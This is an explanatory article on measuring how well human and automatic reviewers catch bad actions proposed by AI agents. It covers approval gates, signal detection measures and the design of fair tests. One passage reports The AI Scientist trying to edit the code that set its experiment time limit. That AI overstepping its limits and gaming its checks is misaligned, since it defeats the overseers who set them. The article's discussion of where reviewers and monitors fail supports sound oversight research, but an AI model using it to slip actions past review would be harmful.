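# Testing human review of AI agents' proposed actions: accuracy, cost and wider authority

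## What does a person do when reviewing an AI agent's proposal?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools. A person gives it a goal in ordinary language, such as fixing a fault in a program or answering a customer's complaint, and the agent works out the steps and takes them. Some steps, such as deleting files, sending emails or moving money, can be hard to undo, so the companies that run agents often make the software wait for a person to approve or reject them first. This is usually called "human in the loop". The person who decides is the reviewer, and whatever the agent submits for a decision is a proposal, whether a single action, a plan or a finished piece of work.

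### From tool call to approval gate

OpenAI's *A business leader’s guide to working with agents* divides an agent into a model that decides what to do next, tools that fetch information or take action, and guardrails that keep the agent within limits. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers, explains that the model only produces a structured request, called a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values that tool needs, such as an order number and an amount. Other software runs the operation and sends the result back to the model. The model then makes another call or finishes, and a long task repeats this loop many times.

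An approval gate sits between an agent's request to use a tool and the execution of that request. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a page of instructions for the company's agent-building toolkit, describes how this works. A developer marks a tool as needing approval, either always or only under certain conditions. When the model requests that tool, the software checks the rule. If approval is required, it holds the call, pauses the run and passes the list of pending calls to the application, which can show them to a person. Once the person has decided, the run resumes where it stopped. The developer can store the run's state and reload it when the answer arrives, so the wait can be long.

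A program can also make the decision. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, "a person or policy" can approve or reject a proposed action, such as a support agent cancelling a customer's order. An automatic reviewer is a model or program that approves, blocks or passes on proposals in a person's place.

### One refund at the gate

In this invented example, an online shop uses an agent that reads complaints, looks up orders and proposes refunds. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* also includes a refund agent among its examples. The shop's agent makes 1,000 proposals a week, and every one goes to a reviewer. Twenty are bad, meaning the reviewer should reject them under the refund policy the shop wrote before anyone counted the bad proposals. The other 980 are good.

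Suppose a customer writes that an $84 kettle arrived cracked. The agent reads the message and calls a tool that looks up the order. Neither step changes anything, so the shop allows both without approval. The agent then requests the refund tool, giving the order number and the amount, $84, and the run pauses.

The shop's programmers decide what the reviewer sees at this point, and it can be very little. The sample program in OpenAI's instructions shows the agent's name, the tool's name and the values in the call, then asks for a yes or no. For the kettle, the reviewer would see one line with an order number and a price, but not the customer's message, the order record, the refund policy or the steps that led the agent to its request.

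Now suppose that a colleague had already refunded the kettle by phone on Tuesday. A second refund would be a bad proposal, but its one-line prompt would be identical to the prompt for a good one. The reviewer could tell them apart only by opening the order history. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues raised this difficulty in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper from the time of GPT-4. They wrote that the company deploying an agent has to make sure users know enough to understand what they are approving, and that a user with many decisions to make must make each one quickly, with less time to consider it.

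If the reviewer approves, the refund tool runs, the money leaves the shop's account and the model receives confirmation. The agent can then write to the customer. If the reviewer rejects, the tool does not run and the model receives a message instead. The reviewer's software can supply this message (for example, "already refunded on Tuesday"); otherwise the toolkit sends a standard one. The agent might then close the case or propose a refund of $40, which would again need review. A mistaken rejection therefore keeps the customer waiting while the agent, and probably the reviewer, go over the same complaint a second time.

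The toolkit also lets a reviewer approve a tool for the rest of a run. This gives the agent little extra authority if each run handles one complaint. But if one run handles a whole morning's queue, a reviewer who does this for the kettle refund would let every later refund in the queue go through unreviewed.

### Where else people review

The gate is only one place where a person can step in. The table shows the main points of review as they might look in the refund shop.

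| Point of review | What happens in the refund shop |
|---|---|
| Rules set in advance | A manager forbids refunds above $500 and lets the agent look up orders freely |
| Plans | A reviewer reads how the agent intends to handle 60 complaints about the same kettle before it starts |
| Single actions | A reviewer approves or rejects each refund |
| Live monitoring | A supervisor follows the agent's log as it works and can stop it |
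| Finished work | An auditor goes through the week's refunds on Friday |

Rules set in advance fix the agent's authority level, which is the set of actions it may take without prior approval. People can review an agent's finished work before or after it takes effect. A programmer who reads an agent's code before adding it to a product is still deciding on a proposal, while the shop's auditor on Friday is looking at money that has already gone. Shavit and colleagues drew a sensible rule from this difference, that actions open to review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval.

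For how people divide their effort among these points, the best account so far comes from software developers. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents every day. The interviews turned up four forms of oversight work:

- **A priori control**, which means setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another simply used the default settings.
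- **Co-planning**, in which developer and agent draft a plan together and cut the task into small pieces. Some developers wrote the crux of the code themselves to show the agent the way.
- **Real-time monitoring**, which means watching the agent work and stepping in. The developers rarely did it, and when they did they mostly glanced.
- **Post hoc review**, or checking and correcting the output. Developers talked about this more than anything else.

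This list does not include approval of single actions as a separate form. These developers put most of their effort in before the agent started and after it had finished, so responding to permission prompts, the part of oversight that toolkits describe in most detail, may be a fairly small part of what such users do. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that monitoring was rare because the tasks were small and the agents finished them quickly. That explanation applies less as tasks get longer. Stepping in halfway did not work very well. One developer found that a redirected agent never got back on track, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start over.

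Developers also had trouble checking finished work. They found it hard to follow code they had not written, and one spent "quite a bit of time" understanding it just to change something like a font size. They also felt they had to reread everything after each fix, because the agent might have changed other parts.

So they took shortcuts. They skimmed, treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and assumed that passing tests guaranteed correct code. Where they lacked the knowledge to judge, they trusted the agent. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, shipped a feature written in it after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". A record of the developer's effort would show a thorough review, but it is hard to say what errors that review could have caught.

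The study is limited as evidence about review in general. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers. The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after a run, which helped to produce a list in that order. More importantly, the study relies on what the developers said they did, and nobody counted the errors they caught or missed.

### Why a reviewer's presence is weak evidence

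Samir Passi, one of the three researchers behind the interviews, takes the argument further in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer written with Singh for the research institute Data & Society. Passi and Singh argue that oversight works only if people know what the system can and cannot do, can observe what it is doing, have real control over it, and can intervene in time. Companies tend to provide a way to intervene, such as a pause button or an approval prompt, and neglect the other conditions. The kettle reviewer is in this position, able to stop the refund but unable to see the fact that would justify stopping it. Passi and Singh draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, but they do not measure how often review fails.

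Their primer also retells a case in which looking only at the result would have been risky. During tests of The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI built to automate research, some experiments ran past their time limit. Instead of making them faster, as it was supposed to, the system tried to edit the code that set the limit. A reviewer who saw only a finished experiment would have had no reason to suspect this.

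Reviewing more actions may not help. Amazon Web Services (AWS) warns in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that sending every action to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals". It advises companies to pause agents only for riskier decisions and to log each decision with the time and the reviewer's identity. Such a log can help an investigator, but it proves only that somebody decided. If the refund shop's reviewer clicked "approve" all week without reading, the log would hold 1,000 decisions under that person's name, and all 20 bad refunds would go out. Passi and Singh use the phrase "moral crumple zones" for people in this position, who can be blamed for harm more easily than they can prevent it.

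Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. The article sets no minimum catch rate (the share of bad proposals that reviewers reject). The only number it sets is for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. These requirements do not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in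 the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples from Annex III, so an ordinary refund agent would probably fall outside it. Technical standards may add detail later, but the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

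A company that wants to know whether its arrangement works has to assess the agent, the reviewer and the cost of the pair separately. In the refund shop, the agent's quality depends only on its proposals, of which 20 in 1,000 are bad. The reviewer's quality depends on how many of those 20 the reviewer rejects, and on how many of the 980 good refunds the reviewer rejects by mistake. The example so far gives neither figure, and the shop can't get them from an ordinary week's log unless someone independently works out which proposals were bad. To judge whether it can afford the pair, the shop has to add up what it pays for the model, the reviewer's time and the rework after mistaken rejections.

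The agent's reliability, the reviewer's accuracy and the time review takes are separate measures that are easily confused. If a new model cut the bad proposals from 20 to 5, the shop would have a better agent but would know nothing more about its reviewer. The reviewer might even get worse, since Passi and Singh argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people grow complacent. A reviewer who caught all 20 bad refunds would be doing excellent work, but at 15 minutes per proposal the review would take 250 hours a week, which is more than six full-time jobs. Shavit and colleagues listed the reliability of the agent, the effectiveness of human oversight and the behaviour of agent and user together as separate open problems, but offered no method for measuring how effective oversight is.

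## Which measures show whether a reviewer tells good proposals from bad?

To find the refund reviewer's catch rate, the shop has an auditor recheck one week's 1,000 proposals against the full order records. The auditor marks each refund good or bad under the written policy, and only then looks at what the reviewer decided. The reviewer rejected 63 refunds that week, of which 14 were bad and 49 were good by the auditor's marking.

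### Four possible outcomes

| | Reviewer rejected | Reviewer approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad refunds | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Good refunds | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 63 | 937 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call this a confusion table. The catch rate is the share of bad refunds that the reviewer rejected, here 14 of 20, or 70%. The false rejection rate is the share of good refunds that the reviewer rejected, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Research papers usually call these the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Precision is the share of rejections that were right, here 14 of 63, or 22%. Overall accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, here 945 of 1,000 (14 correct rejections and 931 correct approvals), or 94.5%.

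Precision and accuracy depend on the agent as well as the reviewer, because both change with the base rate, the share of all proposals that are bad. The shop's base rate is 2%, and its reviewer catches 70% of bad refunds and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. If the agent gets worse and 100 of its 1,000 refunds are bad, the same reviewer catches 70 and wrongly rejects 45, so precision rises to 61%. If the agent instead improves until only 5 refunds are bad, the reviewer catches three or four and wrongly rejects about 50, so precision falls to about 7%. A manager who watched only precision would think the reviewer had become careless, even though the drop came from the agent's improvement.

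### Why accuracy and approval rates mislead

If 20 of 1,000 refunds are bad, a reviewer who approves them all without reading them has an accuracy of 98%. The reviewer who stopped 14 of the bad refunds had a lower accuracy, 94.5%, because 49 of that reviewer's 55 mistakes were rejections of good refunds. Since 98% of the refunds are good, accuracy depends mostly on how rarely a reviewer rejects a good one.

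The approval rate is even less informative, because a manager can calculate it without knowing which proposals were bad. The shop's reviewer approved 93.7% of refunds. A reviewer who rejected all 20 bad refunds and 43 good ones would have the same approval rate. So would a reviewer who rejected 63 refunds at random, which would catch about one bad refund on average.

Approval and rejection rates from real products don't by themselves show how well reviewers tell good proposals from bad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. The company takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That is plausible, but if 3% of the commands were bad, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. The figure was 93% in Anthropic's earlier *How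 we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the rise could mean that users have become less careful, that the agent has improved, or that it now asks about different commands. The 39% isn't the share of bad plans that users catch, since they may also reject a plan simply because they want something else.

### Separating discrimination from strictness

The catch rate should be reported with the false rejection rate, because a reviewer can catch every bad proposal by rejecting everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, makes the same point about tests that give credit only for errors caught, which reward suspicion. Some experiments already measure both kinds of error. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of people writing with AI help, counted how often participants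 accepted faulty drafts and how often they doubted or corrected sound ones.

But reviewers can be hard to compare using two rates. If one reviewer catches 86% of bad refunds and wrongly rejects 14% of good ones, and another catches 45% and wrongly rejects 1%, the rates alone don't show which reviewer is better at telling good refunds from bad. Signal detection theory, a model that psychologists use to study perception, makes the comparison possible by separating how well a person can discriminate between two kinds of case from how readily the person says "yes" (here, "reject").

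Suppose the reviewer gives each refund a suspicion score. Scores for good refunds vary, because some honest customers write odd messages, and they form a bell curve. Scores for bad refunds form a second bell curve, which is higher on the suspicion scale but overlaps the first. The reviewer rejects any refund that scores above a chosen threshold. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a study of what people take in without noticing, explains that people can move this threshold according to the payoffs. Moving it raises or lowers the rejection rates for good and bad refunds together, but doesn't change the distance between the curves.

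That distance is written d' (pronounced "d prime"), and the position of the threshold is written c, for criterion:

d' = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 70% gives 0.524 and 5% gives −1.645. For the refund reviewer, d' is 0.524 + 1.645, or about 2.17. On average, bad refunds look 2.17 standard deviations more suspicious to this reviewer than good ones. A reviewer with a d' of zero could not tell them apart.

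The criterion is −½ (0.524 − 1.645), or about 0.56. If it were zero, the threshold would be halfway between the two curves, and the reviewer would miss bad refunds at the same rate as they wrongly rejected good ones. A positive value means the reviewer wants more evidence before rejecting than they would at zero, and so leans toward approval.

The table shows three reviewers who discriminate equally well, with a d' of 2.17, but differ in strictness.

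| c | Bad refunds rejected (of 20) | Good refunds rejected (of 980) | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 136 | 11% | 86.1% |
| 0.56 | 14 | 49 | 22% | 94.5% |
| 1.2 | 9 | 11 | 45% | 97.8% |

Neither of the two reviewers, who appear in the top and bottom rows of the table, is better. Precision and accuracy both rise as the reviewer lets more bad refunds through.

No value of c is correct in itself. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best threshold. With correct decisions counted as costing nothing, it comes to:

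best β = (share of good proposals ÷ share of bad proposals) × (cost of a wrong rejection ÷ cost of a miss)

Here β is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more often a bad proposal produces the threshold level of suspicion than a good one does. In the bell-curve model it equals e raised to the power d' × c, which is about 3.4 for the shop's reviewer. Good refunds outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, so this reviewer's threshold is best only if missing a bad refund is about 14.5 times as harmful as rejecting a good one. A miss would have to be 49 times as harmful to justify the threshold of the strict reviewer in the top row, and about 3.6 times as harmful to justify that of the lenient reviewer in the bottom row. A company can't tell whether its reviewer is too strict until it has decided how much more harmful a missed bad refund is than a rejected good one.

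Both formulas need the two rates, but published tests sometimes leave one out. Anthropic showed one dangerous command to each of 1,053 paid testers, who rejected it 13.6% of the time, but did not report how often they rejected ordinary commands. Their d' would be about 0.8 if they rejected 3% of ordinary commands, the rate at which Claude Code's users reject permission prompts in general, and zero if they rejected 13.6%. Anthropic did publish both rates for its automatic reviewer, which missed 17% of 52 bad actions and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones.

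Small samples also make these measures imprecise. With only 20 bad refunds, a 95% confidence interval for the 70% catch rate runs from about 48% to 85%. Even if the false rejection rate were exactly 5%, d' could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.7. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents hold back when they should, uses the same two formulas and usefully gives an interval for each result.

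A rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no z value. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds half a case to each count of rejections and one case to each total. This hardly changes the result for the shop's reviewer. But it would give someone who approved all 1,000 refunds a d' of about 1.3, purely because good refunds far outnumber bad ones. Any published d' should therefore include the raw counts.

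### Where the assumptions strain

The formulas assume that both bell curves have the same width, that the threshold stays the same during the test, and that someone knows which proposals are actually bad. All three assumptions can fail in agent review.

Bad proposals are rarely all of one kind. Suppose six of the shop's 20 bad refunds are duplicates, like the second refund for the cracked kettle, and look exactly like good refunds on a one-line prompt. The other 14 show plain signs of trouble. A reviewer who catches those 14 and approves the duplicates has the same 70% catch rate as before, but a d' of 2.17 describes neither group, because the reviewer spots the obvious cases easily and can't tell the duplicates from good refunds.

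The error matters if the shop acts on it. Moving the threshold to c = 0 would catch perhaps one more bad refund, whereas the model predicts a rise from 14 to 17. The stricter reviewer would reject duplicates only as often as good refunds, about 14% of the time, and 87 more customers would be refused a good refund. Showing the order history on the screen would help far more. So d' is better understood as a property of the reviewer and the screen together than as a measure of personal skill.

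Thresholds also differ between reviewers, and pooling their decisions hides this. If the strict and lenient reviewers in the table each handled half the refunds, their combined rates would give a d' of about 1.85, though each has a d' of 2.17. Calculating d' for each reviewer and then averaging is safer, provided each has seen enough bad proposals.

These measures also depend on the auditor's marks being correct. The refund policy settles most cases, but people often disagree about whether an agent's action was acceptable, and then the catch rate depends partly on who did the marking. Fairness is an especially hard case. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that signal detection theory can also describe how people detect unfair AI decisions, but only once somebody has chosen a standard of fairness.

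### Studies that apply the theory

The paper by Langer and colleagues was a proposal, but other researchers have used the theory in experiments. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, for example, describes two online experiments on people checking information that AI had extracted. Changing what participants learned beforehand or how the screen presented the information affected how well they detected errors.

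Similar accuracy can hide differences in how much evidence people need before they say yes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone. Others saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, in some cases with an explanation or tools for exploring alternatives. A further group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in d'. But those who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said the theme was there, with c between 0.19 and 0.34 lower than for people working alone. The group with tools but no recommendation had roughly the same threshold as people working alone.

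Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d', but their knowledge made no difference to c. If this also holds for agent review, teaching reviewers the refund policy may help them spot bad refunds without correcting a threshold that the screen has shifted. The evidence is thin, though, because each person judged only 20 puzzles and a "hit" meant finding a theme, which is quite different from stopping a bad action.

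*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to far more data, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people in ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they rejected its advice 80% of the time if the advice was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right. The 80% catch rate alone therefore makes them look better at telling good advice from bad than they were.

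Those two rates give a d' of only about 0.43, so people were mostly sticking to their first answer whatever the AI advised. Berger and colleagues conclude that people don't discriminate well enough between correct and incorrect advice. The 0.43 covers only cases where the person already disagreed with the AI, so it isn't a general score for human review. Comparing c across papers also requires checking the definitions, because Berger and colleagues count accepting correct advice as a hit, which reverses the sign of c.

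The clearest case of a misleading accuracy score comes from AI reviewers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The researchers varied how detailed an account the models saw of the checks behind each recommendation, and whether labels showed which restaurant each customer review described. Without labels, accuracy fell from 80% with no account to 70% with the most detailed one. The models still caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations, and d' rose from 2.42 to 2.68. Accuracy fell because the models became more inclined to reject recommendations. The criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.58, and wrong rejections rose from 39% to 60% of sound recommendations. A company that responded by buying a more capable reviewer would not have addressed this. Labels made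 wrong rejections less common in every model, though in three of the five they still rose as the accounts became more detailed.

Chen and colleagues also calculated that, in an unlabelled batch with half the items flawed, the extra suspicion from a detailed account was worthwhile only if missing a flawed item was about fifteen times as harmful as rejecting a good one. With the same error rates but only 2% of items flawed, as in the refund shop, a miss would have to be over 700 times as harmful.

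None of these experiments had people approve or reject an agent's actions, so they support the method more than any particular number for human reviewers. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a rival method. It compares people's results with what an ideally rational person would achieve on the same task, and divides the shortfall into losses from following the AI too much or too little and losses from failing to tell cases apart. Calculating these losses requires setting the payoffs first, which is a burden, but companies would also have to do this to choose a threshold sensibly.

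### Weighting mistakes by severity

A catch rate counts every bad proposal equally, even though a refund that is $3 too high does little harm and a refund to a fraudster may lead to many more fraudulent claims. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Measuring this requires grading the bad proposals by severity, preferably before anyone knows which ones the reviewer missed.

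Anthropic had a model grade coding sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. A fully reversible action confined to the user's own workspace scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scored 10. A separate scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, because a destructive command the user requested differs from one the agent chose itself.

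Errors can then be weighted by grade. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) studied an automatic guard that either allows an action or sends it to a person, and gave a needless interruption a weight of 1, a lesser miss 5 and a catastrophic miss 50. Suppose 4 of the refund shop's 20 bad refunds are in the worst class, and the shop uses these weights, counting each wrong rejection as 1. If the reviewer's six misses are all lesser ones, the week's score is 30 for the misses plus 49 for the wrong rejections, or 79. If the six include all four of the worst, the score is 259. The catch rate is 70% in both cases, and d' and c are also the same.

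However, the choice of weights can decide the result. On Turan's 125 test actions, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to send almost everything to a person. Turan acknowledges that this follows from the 50-to-1 ratio and would change with a less extreme one. The mix of actions also mattered, since only 42 of the 125 were safe. In the refund shop, the same weights would favour approving everything, with a penalty of 280 points, over rejecting everything, with a penalty of 980. Anyone who reports a weighted score should set the weights before the test and show how the result changes under other reasonable ones.

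A simpler method is to report the worst class separately and set a limit for it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* takes this approach to scoring people who work with AI. In areas that concern risk, a single critical failure fails the whole area, however good the average. When the rules were tried on simulated candidates, a careless slip averaged out over two tasks, but a leak of private information still led to a fail. The shop could similarly fail any reviewer who missed one of the four worst refunds, even with a 95% catch rate. With only four such cases, though, a reviewer could easily pass by luck.

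### Time, confidence and interventions

Companies can collect some figures without knowing which proposals were bad, which makes these figures tempting substitutes for measures of accuracy. The most common is decision time. A very short time can prove that a review was inadequate, since nobody reads a 400-line program change in two seconds, but a long time is much weaker evidence that a review was good. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who got a plain recommendation took 28.9 seconds per puzzle and people who explored the evidence took 48.5, with no significant difference in accuracy.

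People's own accounts of their care have the same weakness. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, 47.7% of survey respondents believed they read the requests carefully. Some of them may, but the survey can't show whether they would notice a bad request. The research review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) recommends recording attempts to check an AI's answer separately from successful checks, because people can try to check and fail.

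Stated confidence is more useful if the test also has the right answers. If a reviewer is less confident when wrong, the company can send the doubtful decisions to a second person. Among Chen and colleagues' AI reviewers, one model's confidence dropped by 15.7 points out of 100 when it wrongly rejected sound work. The model with the most wrong rejections had a confidence of 94.4 when it wrongly rejected work and 94.9 when it rightly accepted it, so its confidence could not have been used to find those errors. People can be miscalibrated too. In a 400-person experiment on ways to curb reliance on AI, described in the same research review, some participants became more confident after poor decisions.

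Graded answers also let the tester check the shape of the two bell curves. If the reviewer rates each refund's suspiciousness from 1 to 5, the tester can calculate the catch rate and false rejection rate at every possible cut-off. Plotting these pairs shows whether the curves have the same width, which the tester can't learn from a single yes-or-no decision per refund.

The number of interventions is the mirror image of the approval rate and has the same flaw. It also leaves out what the agent does after an intervention. The refund agent might respond to a rejection by proposing the same payment as store credit, which a tired reviewer then approves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) argues that a permission screen is useful only when it changes what the agent finally does. It therefore compares how much overreach each arrangement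 blocked and how many of the required actions the agent still completed, along with the number of prompts and the total time people spent on them. Reported with those other measures, the number of prompts is informative because it shows how much effort the protection required.

### The smallest useful report

A report on a reviewer can be short. It should give:

- The four counts in the confusion table, with the standard that decided which proposals were bad. For the refund reviewer these are 14, 6, 49 and 931.
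- The catch rate and the false rejection rate, each with a confidence interval. For the refund reviewer, the catch rate is 70% (48% to 85%) and the false rejection rate is 5% (about 4% to 7%).
- The base rate in the test and the best estimate of it in ordinary work, so that readers can recalculate precision for the conditions they expect.
- The misses in each severity class, with every miss in the worst class described individually.
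- The number of bad actions that took effect in the end, including any that the agent proposed again after a rejection.
- The typical decision time, since a catch rate measured at two minutes per refund may not hold at twenty seconds.

Readers can calculate accuracy, d' and c from the four counts, but they can't recover the counts from an accuracy of 94.5% alone. A reviewer could also reach that accuracy by approving all 20 bad refunds and wrongly rejecting 35 good ones.

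## How is a fair test of reviewers designed?

To test reviewers, a tester gives them proposals already known to be good or bad and counts how many of each kind they reject. The refund shop's auditor did something similar by rechecking a week's work, but that week included only 20 bad refunds. In a planned test, the shop can include as many as it likes. However, reviewers may behave differently when they know they are being tested, or when bad proposals are far more common than usual.

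### Building good and bad proposals

The tester first writes down what makes a proposal bad. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* distinguished whether the task called for an action from whether the person would like the agent to take it without asking. A user who requests an airport ride may still want the agent to check before paying for it. The study counted an action as overreach only if it went beyond the task. Similarly, the refund shop should score reviewers against its written policy, regardless of how generous they would like to be.

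Good and bad proposals should differ only in the detail that makes the bad ones bad. The tester could take the $84 refund for the cracked kettle and write two versions of its order history, one with no earlier refund and one with a refund already issued on Tuesday. The product, price and customer's message stay the same, so a reviewer can't do well by rejecting expensive items or badly written complaints. No reviewer should see both versions, so half the reviewers get the good version of the kettle refund and the bad version of another refund, and the other half get the reverse.

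The permission study lacked this matching for private data. Both actions that read private data were overreach, while the spending, sending and deleting actions included some that the task required and some that it didn't. A participant who refused every request for private data would have got both right without thinking about the task.

The bad proposals also need a realistic spread of difficulty. If the shop collects only errors that its reviewers once caught, the test will be too easy. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) avoided this problem when they tested radiologists on mammograms (breast X-rays). Some of their 50 cancer cases were images that a radiologist had passed as normal a year or two before a later screening found the cancer. The shop could include refunds that its reviewers approved and its accountants later questioned.

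### Establishing the right answers

Experts should label the proposals with the full records and plenty of time, without seeing each other's labels. When later events can settle a case, they are better evidence than the experts' opinions. In the study by Evans and colleagues, biopsies had confirmed the cancers, and the normal cases came from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two more years. Payment records can similarly show whether a refund was a duplicate, but not whether a goodwill payment was reasonable.

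Hindsight can also make the test unfair. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of how many cancers radiologists miss range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the person rechecking an old image knows that the patient was later found to have cancer. Similarly, an expert who knows that a refund went to a fraudster will probably find the warning signs obvious. The shop should therefore use everything it knows to decide whether a refund was bad, then ask a different expert, who doesn't know the outcome, whether the reviewer's screen showed enough to reveal the problem.

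Experts may also disagree, and simple percentages hide this when bad proposals are rare. Suppose two auditors each mark 20 of 1,000 refunds as bad, but only 12 refunds are on both lists. They agree on those 12 and on 972 good ones, which is 98.4% agreement, although they disagree about 16 of the 28 refunds that either of them called bad. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

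κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two auditors who each marked a random 2% of refunds as bad would agree 96.08% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.984 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.59. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa covers three or more people, and Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, also works when each item can have several labels.

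How much reviewers agree depends heavily on the question. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and judge the risk of 125 agent actions. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. By contrast, agreement was 0.88 by Krippendorff's alpha when three people labelled what 120 software tools do (read, send, delete, spend and so on) for the permission study.

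These figures don't show that people agree more than models do. Turan's simulated reviewers had different attitudes to risk by design, and the actions were mostly hard cases. The human annotators had a narrower question and a written codebook. Still, people probably find it easier to agree on what an action does than on whether it is too risky. The shop's auditors will probably agree more often when asked "Had anyone already refunded this order?" than when asked "Was this refund too risky?"

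Contested labels also limit the score a sensible reviewer can get. Turan's reference labels were one person's judgments, and the majority view of three simulated reviewers matched them for only 74% of actions. A reviewer who always sided with that majority would have scored 74%, however defensible the majority's view was. Proposals that experts still disagree on after discussion should go in a separate group and not count towards the main catch rate.

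When bad proposals are rare, even a few wrong labels can badly distort the measured catch rate. Suppose the refund shop's auditor wrongly marks 1% of the 980 good refunds as bad. About ten good refunds are then counted with the 20 bad ones, and the reviewer correctly approves nearly all of those ten. The measured catch rate falls from 70% to about 49%. A tester who writes the bad proposals avoids most of this problem, because the tester put the errors in them deliberately.

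### Assigning reviewers and hiding the purpose

The people in the test should resemble those who will do the job and have the same training and time pressure. To compare two screens, the shop should assign participants to them at random. The permission study assigned its first participants at random but later recruited more people for only one group. It reported results for the initial sample separately, so readers can check whether the late recruits changed the results.

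Reviewers shouldn't know which proposals are tests or that the tester is counting missed errors. Telling them "we want to see whether you catch the agent's mistakes" would make them suspicious of every proposal. Participants in the permission study read that it was about collaborating with an AI assistant, which was true but didn't prompt them to look for bad actions. They also saw the actions in one of two orders, so that the overreaching actions didn't cluster at the end.

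The rules for excluding participants and the main analysis should be recorded before the test begins, a practice called preregistration. Otherwise, anyone who can see the results could find a reason to drop a participant whose results are inconvenient. The permission study excluded 8 of its 121 submissions under preregistered rules.

### Laboratory, simulated workday or live queue

A tester can run a trial in three main settings, which differ mostly in how closely they resemble ordinary work.

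| Setting | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial | Every reviewer sees carefully matched proposals, so it is good for comparing screens | Reviewers know it is a test, and bad proposals are usually common |
| Simulated workday | Reviewers know the whole task and judge each action in context | Nothing real is at stake, and the day is short |
| Seeded errors in a live queue | Reviewers are doing their real job, with bad proposals almost as rare as usual | It is slow, and needs safeguards against real harm |

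The 113-participant permission study simulated a workday in which 7 of the 18 actions (39%) were overreach. In the refund shop, only 2% of refunds are bad. A laboratory trial with that rate would need 2,500 refunds to include 50 bad ones, which would take about 42 hours to review at a minute each. It makes more sense to use a laboratory trial to choose between screens and a live test to estimate the catch rate in ordinary work.

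### Seeding errors without causing harm

A seeded error is a known bad proposal that a tester places among ordinary ones. In the refund shop, a test program would write a refund request for an invented customer and add it to the reviewer's queue in the usual format. No agent made the request, so approving it would not restart a paused run. The payment software would also keep a hidden list of test requests and block payment on them, whatever the reviewer decided.

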